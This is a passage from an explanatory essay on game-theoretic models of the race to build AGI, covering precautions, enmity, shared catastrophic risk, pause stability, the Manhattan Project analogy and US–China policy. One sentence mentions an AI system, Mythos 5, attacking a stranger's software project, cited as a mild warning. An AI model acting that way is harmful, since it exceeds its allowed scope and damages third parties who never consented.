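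Catching up therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of laggard. Once a highly hostile state draws level, it can get the same performance from an older version that it understands better, so it becomes more careful and the risk to both states falls. A moderately hostile state that had been waiting starts to deploy, and the risk rises. A hostile laggard can also make the leader less careful, because the leader wants to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

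This complicates the 2013 result that, when capabilities are public, a close race is the most dangerous kind. It also means that the danger of the competition between the United States and China depends not only on the seven-month gap between their models, but also on how bad each government thinks the other's victory would be and whether a developer seven months behind could win by taking more risks.

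Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one of their examples, with enmity set at 0.3, the outcome depends on the chance that a state causes a disaster when it deploys the most powerful version it can. If this chance is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys while one is behind, and both use only a safer version if they draw level. If it is below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall danger, because both states would start using a version they had been afraid to deploy.

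Economists call this risk compensation. Safety research can still be worthwhile, because further improvements reduce the danger again once states are already deploying their most powerful versions. The worrying case is a technology that has become just safe enough to use. Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the risk in this model. The main results also hold when Stafford and colleagues add more states or assume that a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

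Some evidence from human players supports the idea that falling behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but added to the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

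The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players in the 90% group chose the unsafe option about as often as those in the 60% group, and a separate measure of people's taste for risk did not predict their choices. In Fernández Domingos and Han's exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this pattern was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

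These findings came from a search made after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. In addition, the setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Still, the players' response to their opponents resembles the step-by-step cutting of precautions in the 2013 model, and it occurred even among people who faced a maximum risk of 90%.

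### Luck and the value of openness

Luck plays no part in the 2013 race once the teams have their scores. A lead of 0.001 wins as surely as a lead of 0.5. Real research is less predictable, and the weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the 2013 model, with two states as the competitors, but made the winner partly a matter of chance. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

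exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, and the model becomes the 2013 model with two teams.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a race in which enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44. When decisiveness (m) is below 6, the race is safer if capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own. When m is above 6, the race is safer if each state knows only its own.

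Luck removes much of the danger when two states know that they are exactly level. In the 2013 model, the slightest cut in precautions would win the race, so both states keep cutting until they have none left. With some luck involved, a cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by only εm/4. Winning is worth se more than losing, but the cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = 2/(me). With an enmity of 1, level rivals take complete precautions if m is 2, precautions of 0.5 if m is 4, and precautions of 0.1 if m is 20.

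When each state knows only its own capability, the danger is that a weak state may cut its precautions in the hope that its rival is weak too. Luck does less to discourage this, and it gives the careless state a better chance of winning. If capabilities were public, a state that was far behind would see that cutting precautions could hardly help it. Public knowledge therefore makes rivals more careful when their capabilities are far apart and less careful when they are close, and the second effect is larger only when small leads are decisive.

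Emery-Xu and colleagues disagree only partly with the 2013 model. Armstrong and colleagues also found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, as in the third row of the table. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that it can also be safer when enmity is high. Having no knowledge of anyone's capability, including one's own, remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own. This is of little practical use, because a developer can hardly avoid finding out how well its own models work.

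The dispute over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s shows how private knowledge can speed up a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped to discourage the United States but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own intercontinental missiles. By the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had over 1,000.

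The launch of the satellite Sputnik the same year had a similar effect for the opposite reason. It publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States, whose own satellite programme had been delayed, launched one within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases cannot test it. Each also has other explanations, such as the prestige of being first into space.

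It is hard to say how decisive the race to AGI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as researchers grow surer of what they have to do, because extra effort then leads more predictably to success. If so, publishing capabilities would be safest early in a technology's development and most dangerous near the end. A government might not know which stage it had reached, and exaggerated claims that AGI is imminent could make it cut precautions too soon.

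### The German bomb that the Allies feared

In these models, competitors may lack information, but they do not misjudge the odds. In the 2013 model with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead in capability takes precautions of 0.4. If it wrongly believed that it was only 0.1 ahead, it would take precautions of 0.1. Even with no change in the rival's behaviour, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 90%.

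The Allies made a mistake of this kind during the Second World War. The historian Alex Wellerstein traces what they knew about German work on an atomic bomb in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). American fears peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, the physicist who led the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German programme, but assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues and had started earlier.

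The Germans understood the possibilities about as well as the Americans but drew the opposite conclusion. By the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued research on a modest scale. While the Americans overestimated their rival, the Germans underestimated theirs, because they thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed either. TIME reported that leading German physicists had thought such weapons were a hundred years away.

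The American atomic bomb project accelerated just as Germany, its supposed competitor, stopped being one. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he refused to treat that as final while any doubt remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist at Los Alamos who left the project when it became clear there was no race.

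Groves's caution is understandable, because wrongly assuming that there was no German bomb might have lost the Allies the war, whereas wrongly assuming that there was one would have wasted money and effort. A government unsure about a rival's progress towards AGI might reason the same way. Wellerstein adds that fear of a German bomb was convenient for people who wanted to speed up the American project, such as Compton.

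It is less clear that this fear of a German bomb made the Manhattan Project careless. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but some concern remained until the first test, Trinity. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the choice of speed over safety partly to uncertainty about German progress. They cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would not have supported a bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

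The Trinity nuclear test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Fear of a German bomb can explain the Manhattan Project's haste in 1942 much better than the decision to go ahead with the test. By 1945 the project had other purposes, including use of the bomb against Japan. The example suggests that a competitor may keep hurrying after its original reason for doing so has gone.

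### What the models leave out

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its precautions once, before it has learned anything from building the AI. A real developer might slow down after discovering a serious danger shortly before release, or wait to see what goes wrong with a rival's product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that companies may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experience. A race to the bottom can still occur in their model if being first is valuable enough, but some companies may enter later than would be best for society.

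Rivals that meet repeatedly can also respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that earn profits continuously and can change speed at any moment. Because a company that speeds up may provoke its rival to do the same, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium even without a government to enforce it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers pacts in which a leader shares knowledge with a laggard that agrees not to race.

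In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a repeated race, restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues could not have found this effect, since the teams in their model never get a chance to react. Their finding that ignorance is safest is therefore a poor guide for companies trying to keep an agreement to slow down.

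The earlier models also assume that competitors either have information or lack it, although a developer can often choose what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own model. A public warning helps others prepare, but competitors can also take it as a sign that the laboratory has made progress. The laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they are the most likely to keep quiet.

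Rewarding laboratories for warnings does not fully solve this problem. In Ding's model, a larger reward produces more warnings, but over a range of cases it also makes the rival more likely to accelerate after each one. Ding found no proof that a real warning has had this effect. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme shortly afterwards, but it may have planned to do so anyway. There is better evidence that rumours of progress can prompt a competitor to act. OpenAI reported that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough.

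A single winner is another strong assumption. Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue in Lawfare that competition in AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy a leader's knowledge. The 2013 model can represent this in part by lower enmity. If the losing team still gets 60% of the value of winning, e is 0.4, and two teams with μ = 1 that knew nothing about their capabilities would take complete precautions. But if the loser also builds an AI, that second system could cause a disaster too.

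Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the overall danger, as they might when a win is only partial. In the 2013 example with two teams, μ and e set to 1, and no knowledge of capabilities, each team takes precautions of 0.5. If the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally towards safety, each takes 0.25, because a winning team gets half the benefit of its own care but gives up as much speed as before. Partial wins could therefore make developers less eager to hurry but also less willing to take precautions.

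The models probably overstate how much precautions lower a team's score. In the 2013 model, each point of precautions takes off a full point, but some safety work also makes a system better at its job. Suppose that improved performance restores a fraction b of the lost points, so that the score is x − (1 − b)s. Cutting precautions then does less to help a team win, and the equilibrium for teams that know neither their own nor their rivals' capabilities becomes s = μ/(en(1 − b)), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and μ and e at 1, precautions rise from 0.5 to 0.67 if a quarter of the lost points are restored, and to 1 if half are. Checking whether a system cares about people who are not its customers is unlikely to restore that many.

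## Whether a danger shared by all rivals stops the race

In the 2013 model, no team can regard a disaster as worse than a hated rival's victory. A real catastrophe could be much worse than defeat, since a defeated country would probably survive, while an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone. Game theorists who have recently studied the race disagree about whether a great enough danger would lead rational rivals to hold back out of self-interest.

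### How the danger can drop out of the decision

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger does not discourage anyone, however large it is. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader, who pays a cost I, and the other becomes the follower. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are:

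Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, because the catastrophe hurts the follower as much as the leader. A player that expects its rival to deploy prefers to go first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The loss cancels out of this comparison, and as long as S is below one half, the player deploys once V is above

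I/((1 − 2S)π).

A player with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth 0. The danger then counts in full, and deploying pays in expectation only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Suppose that I is 1, the chance of safety is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. Players start deploying at a prize of 1.25, whatever D is. But the expected payoff from deploying is positive only if the prize is above 3.75 when D is 10, or above 26.25 when D is 100. With a prize of 2 and a D of 10, the leader's expected payoff is −1.4 and the follower's is −2. Each player would therefore rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed.

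Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In the example, it is 2.5 wide when D is 10 and 25 wide when D is 100, so a greater danger makes reckless deployment possible over a wider range of prizes. Someone who counted both players' losses would wait even longer, until the prize reached 6.25 when D is 10 or 51.25 when D is 100.

The region exists if the first threshold is lower than the second:

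I/((1 − 2S)π) < (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

Multiplying both sides by π(1 − S)(1 − 2S) gives

I(1 − S) < (1 − 2S)(I + (1 − π)D).

Subtracting I(1 − 2S) from both sides leaves IS < (1 − 2S)(1 − π)D, so the condition is

D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

The condition in Tan's paper is different and depends on V. It cannot follow from the two thresholds, because neither contains V. If the follower gets nothing, any D above zero creates a suicide region. If the follower gets 40% of the prize and the other numbers stay the same, D has to be above 10, because a player that does well from second place has less reason to hurry.

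Tan thinks the model explains why the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about extinction. It may, but the two governments would also have accelerated if they had not believed the warnings.

### When holding back is stable

The shared cost c also cancels in the RAND game, but only if the rival hurries. With the numbers from the first section, a country whose rival hurries expects 6 − c if it hurries too and 4 − c if it takes care, so hurrying is better by 2 whatever the value of c. If the rival is careful, taking care is better whenever c is above 2.

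In the game that Abraham and colleagues describe, a country should take care if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 2/c. That threshold is two in three when c is 3, but one in 50 when c is 100. When the danger is greater, a country therefore needs less trust in its rival to justify taking care. But a country that is certain its rival will hurry has no reason to take care, however great the danger.

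Katzke and Futerman also regard the race as a coordination game. They start from the main premise of people who want the United States to race, which is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. A decisive lead would probably require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. Such a leap would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enough power to threaten democracy at home.

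Such a race could also start a war, since a state might attack a rival's project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see three reasons a rival might not attack, none of them reassuring. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The leader might keep its project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, which implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

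Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the chance of losing control. They argue that anyone who accepts the premise should think the danger is greater, and should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state does best to hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. Even far from perfect inspections could provide that much confidence. But these numbers are only illustrative. The RAND game with a shared loss of 3 is also a coordination game, but in that game a state needs six times as much confidence that its rival will hold back.

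Their argument applies even to governments that put their own country before humanity. Arthur Compton, who had feared a German bomb in 1942, later said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, but a state that cares only about its own survival might take that risk. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States regards these outcomes as equally bad, it goes ahead. It would hold back if it could somehow become confident that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was only 5%.

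*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a rule for when mutual restraint is stable. Suppose nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence, and a state that builds it alone either wins or causes a disaster k times as bad as winning is good. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint if the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large.

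The harm from losing the race affects only what a state should do if its rival might build. It does not affect this rule, because neither side loses if both hold back. One reader of the post objected that a leader might expect superintelligence to prevent ageing, and so might see victory as the difference between dying and living almost forever. For such a leader, k could be small, and even a large chance of disaster might not be enough to deter them from building.

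### What it would take for a pause to hold

Roussel and colleagues examine in more detail when a pause on superintelligence would be in the interest of each of two states that must decide whether to pause or race. The outcome depends on the capability gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how uncertain the technology is. The winner's advantage runs from 0, when second place is as good as first, to 1, when second place is worthless. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be many times larger. Greater uncertainty makes it harder to predict who will win.

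In this model, a state that pauses and still wins causes no disaster, but a state that races and wins causes one 15% of the time. The 15% is a rough judgment that Roussel and colleagues made after looking at surveys of AI researchers' opinions, and nobody has measured the risk itself. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but they chose a higher figure to include other disasters, such as a permanent loss of human control. They also cite survey results in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

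Suppose the states are evenly matched, second place is worthless and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). Racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, each state expects 0.50 from a mutual pause and 0.33 from racing alone, so neither wants to break the pause. But if the rival races, racing is worth −0.03 and pausing −0.19. Both states would then race, although both would prefer a mutual pause.

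The table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to evenly matched rivals and to a leader that would win 88% of the time if both states paused. It shows how bad losing control has to be for each outcome to occur.

| Outcome | Level rivals | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemption:** both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
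| **Trust:** both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| **Safe Harmony:** both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A clear lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing alone, and it gives up that opportunity only if the cost is above 3.6. Above that level, the pause no longer depends on trust, because the leader would pause even if the laggard raced, and the laggard, knowing this, does best to pause as well.

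A smaller advantage from winning also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the harm a disaster must cause for a pause between evenly matched rivals to be stable falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect, because cutting corners then does less to secure a win. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The rise is less than threefold because, in this model, a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

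The highest threshold in the table generously assumes that a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and that its win would be safe. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%, which is worth doing whatever the rival does if a disaster would be bad enough. A state that really stopped work would have almost no chance of winning, so its pause would hardly reduce the danger from a rival that carried on. Mutual restraint could still be stable, but each state would have to trust the other to pause, even if the harm from a disaster were far above 8.9.

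Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful than they once did. They cite expert warnings and opinion polls since 2023, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up. These are signs of concern, but a government can found an institute and keep racing. Roussel and colleagues currently see limited room for a moratorium.

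### What happens if a player waits

Tan compares only leading with following, so somebody always deploys. The other models also let both sides hold back. Adding that outcome to Tan's example shows how much of the disagreement comes from leaving it out. In the table, the follower gets nothing, and if both players rush, each has an even chance of leading.

| Prize (V) | Loss (D) | Both wait | Deploy while the rival waits | Both rush | Wait while the rival deploys | Game |
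|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −2 | Coordination game |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | −17 | −18.5 | −20 | Coordination game |

Tan's suicide region, which includes the first and last rows, is a coordination game. At a prize of 5, raising the loss from 10 to 100 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Tan's gloomy finding that the region widens with the danger is therefore close to the RAND finding that a large shared loss makes restraint stable. In practice, the two findings differ in whether each player can believe that the other will wait.

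Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the period before a race begins, when countries can still choose restraint. Tan assumes that once the race is under way, a player should expect its rival to accelerate. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think it is unrealistic to be certain that a rival will race no matter what, because a state that races may persuade its rival to race too. They do not say what a state should do if it did have that certainty.

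In 2025 they denied that a true race to AGI had begun. They noted that governments were investing little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and that many developers let anyone download their best models. This makes a race look less inevitable, but it is stronger evidence about governments than about companies, which were already competing hard.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also try to show that racing is not always a state's best choice. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. These changes are not enough, because a state that is sure of its rival's restraint is now indifferent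 between racing and holding back, and a state with any doubt still does better by racing. Their argument works only if disaster is likely or bad enough to make racing alone worse than mutual restraint, or if a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

The danger can discourage a player from deploying even if its rival might deploy. In Tan's example, a player that deploys causes a catastrophe 20% of the time. Suppose that waiting would lower the chance of catastrophe to 10%, because the rival is as likely to wait as to deploy. The player would then deploy only for a prize above 2.5 if D is 10, or above 13.75 if D is 100. If waiting did not lower the chance, the threshold would be 1.25 in both cases. Even if waiting lowered the chance only to 18%, the threshold would be 3.75 when D is 100.

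Waiting could have the same effect if the rival did deploy, but later and with a safer system. In Tan's model the chance of safety is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. If ten months of research gives an 80% chance of safety, about 14 months gives 90%, so four extra months would halve the danger. Tan's comparison leaves out this benefit because it gives the leader and the follower the same chance of safety, as if the rival would deploy the same system at the same moment.

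Tan accepts that the danger can affect a country's decisions in some circumstances. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also expects a leader to weigh the full danger of AGI if reliable monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. But near the end of the race, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a laggard that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat.

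American models lead Chinese ones by seven months on average, so the leading American developer has some room to wait without losing to China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have much less room to wait without losing to one another. The shared danger is therefore more likely to deter the American government from racing China than to deter a company from racing its domestic rivals, unless the government expects China to steal the leading model or catch up suddenly.

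Restraint may also become harder over time. Abraham and colleagues consider a repeated game in which AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and a country that breaks an agreement to be careful faces a rival that hurries from then on. Mutual care can be stable even if the shared harm would be too small to deter haste in a single round. This requires that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and that, in the meantime, countries do better when both are careful than when both hurry. As AGI gets closer, a country that breaks the agreement has less to fear, because the race may end before its rival can respond.

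Repeating the game does not encourage cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-off game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Repeating this game makes the rivalry worse, as does the prospect of powerful new weapons or a pre-emptive strike. But Root finds that an accumulating risk of misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

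### Whether an accident would change behaviour

Tan doubts the common expectation that a serious but survivable accident would frighten governments into cooperating. An accident might convince both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but in Tan's model the size of the loss does not affect when they deploy. An accident could even speed up the race if each player believed its own system was safer than its rival's. Tan expects an accident to help only if governments respond by changing the rewards, for example by making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

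However, an accident can also teach developers that their methods are less likely to work. A failed AGI produces no prize, so this lesson matters even in Tan's model. If the chance of safety in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the players wait to deploy until the prize reaches 2.5 instead of 1.25. This is still far too early, because with a loss of 10, the prize above which deployment has a positive expected value rises from 3.75 to 17.5.

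In the RAND game, an accident could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game if it raised both governments' estimate of the shared cost from 1 to 3. Each government would still hurry unless it thought its rival had probably raised its estimate too. A public accident that both governments investigated together might give them that confidence. A secret accident would frighten only the country where it happened, and that country would have little reason to think its rival was slowing down.

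Abraham and colleagues mention that small accidents could also cause a public backlash that delays the country responsible, so that haste no longer gives it much of an advantage. If this raised a careful country's chance of beating a hurried rival from 25% to 40%, the gain from hurrying alone would fall from 2 to 0.8 under the original payoffs, which is less than the shared loss of 1. Mutual care would then be stable even though neither government had become more afraid of a catastrophe.

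An accident's effect on the race would depend on what people blamed for it. If it seemed to come from one company's negligence, competitors could say that their own systems were safe and carry on. They would find that harder to claim if the accident came from a training method that every developer used. Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project was a very mild warning. Nobody was harmed, so it is a poor guide to what governments would do after an accident that killed thousands of people.

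## What governments expect to gain by being first

In the models described so far, the pressure to hurry depends on how much better it is to finish first than second. Governments have not put a number on that difference, but American officials have said they expect winning to bring military superiority, faster economic growth, control over the rules other countries follow, and protection from a rival with the same powers.

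In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country could gain these benefits without being the first to build AGI, for example if its companies sold the most AI even though a rival had trained a better model a few months earlier. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put more weight on timing. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), it expected the country that led in technologies with first-mover advantages to tip the balance of power in its favour.

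The economic gains could be very large. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that if AI could do most or all work, a country's economic power would depend heavily on how much AI it could run, much as it depends on labour today. A country would then benefit from having many chips and power stations as well as the best model.

A government may also want to be first to avoid what it would lose if a rival won. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described the fear that American economic and military dominance would disappear if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. This fear corresponds to enmity in the 2013 model. A government with high enmity may hurry even if it expects to gain little from its own victory.

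### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers that could make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. Robot-run factories would then produce the new weapons in enormous numbers.

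Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead in technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

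If a century of progress took ten years, a one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years would match the technological gap between the coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. The seven-month lead of American models over Chinese ones would equal about six years, which is a real advantage but probably not enough to decide a war between great powers.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent by using better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors against every missile fired. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence. Nobody can test either view yet, but a government might still act on the fear of losing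 its deterrent, which would make a crisis more dangerous.

Aschenbrenner then argues that China could catch up. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. But in a decade China had added electricity capacity about equal to the United States' total, so it might be able to build larger data centres. It could also steal the algorithms, or even a finished model, from poorly protected American laboratories.

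Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a long lead partly for safety. With a two-year lead, a country could stop for six months during the most dangerous stage of development and still be first, which it could not do with a two-month lead. He considers an early treaty unrealistic because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He argues that the United States should first make its victory certain and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

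The 2013 model supports part of this. When capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. But a country that gets its lead by skipping precautions has already given up some of the safety the lead was supposed to provide. If it saves six months by cutting tests and later stops for six months to run them, it has used up the time it saved and is no safer, unless the later tests are more useful. Aschenbrenner could reply that they would be, since researchers would have more advanced systems to study.

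The leader would also have to want to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They share Katzke and Futerman's worries about a preventive attack and a dictatorship at home.

### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The commission's 2024 report recommended that Congress create a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give orders for the necessary equipment the government's top priority rating.

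The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission had based its call on "threadbare evidence". The commission's own findings partly support this complaint. They describe Chinese work on AI for economic growth and military uses such as drones and decision-making, but mention no Chinese programme to build AGI. They also rank the United States ahead of China in models, advanced chips and total computing power.

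Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, defended the proposal in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on intelligence agencies for a warning. Arthur Compton reasoned similarly about the German bomb in 1942. This assumption is a sensible precaution, but a government that follows it will keep racing even if its rival is not, because a lack of evidence can never reassure it.

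When the interviewer also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks and said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. This is a good answer to who should own AGI, but it assumes that somebody will control it.

### How racing became policy

President Trump began his second term in January 2025 by rescinding his predecessor's executive order on AI and calling for American dominance in the field. His administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, compared the competition to the space race and said the United States had to win. According to Ford (2025), the plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and the innovation pillar includes removing red tape.

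Trump kept to this position after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 12 September 2026 that companies should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), Trump replied the next day that he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

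Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the same proposal an American strategy to contain China. European governments said that halting AI was not an option. The American and Chinese objections contradict each other, but both make a joint slowdown harder, because each side would have to trust the other to keep to it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and expects it to pass no major safety law before a serious incident.

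### Slowing the rival with chip controls

A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, because the quality of a model depends heavily on the computing power used to train it. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years.

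Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. Without chip smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the United States would add ten times as much, and if the US government allowed large exports of advanced chips, only about twice as much.

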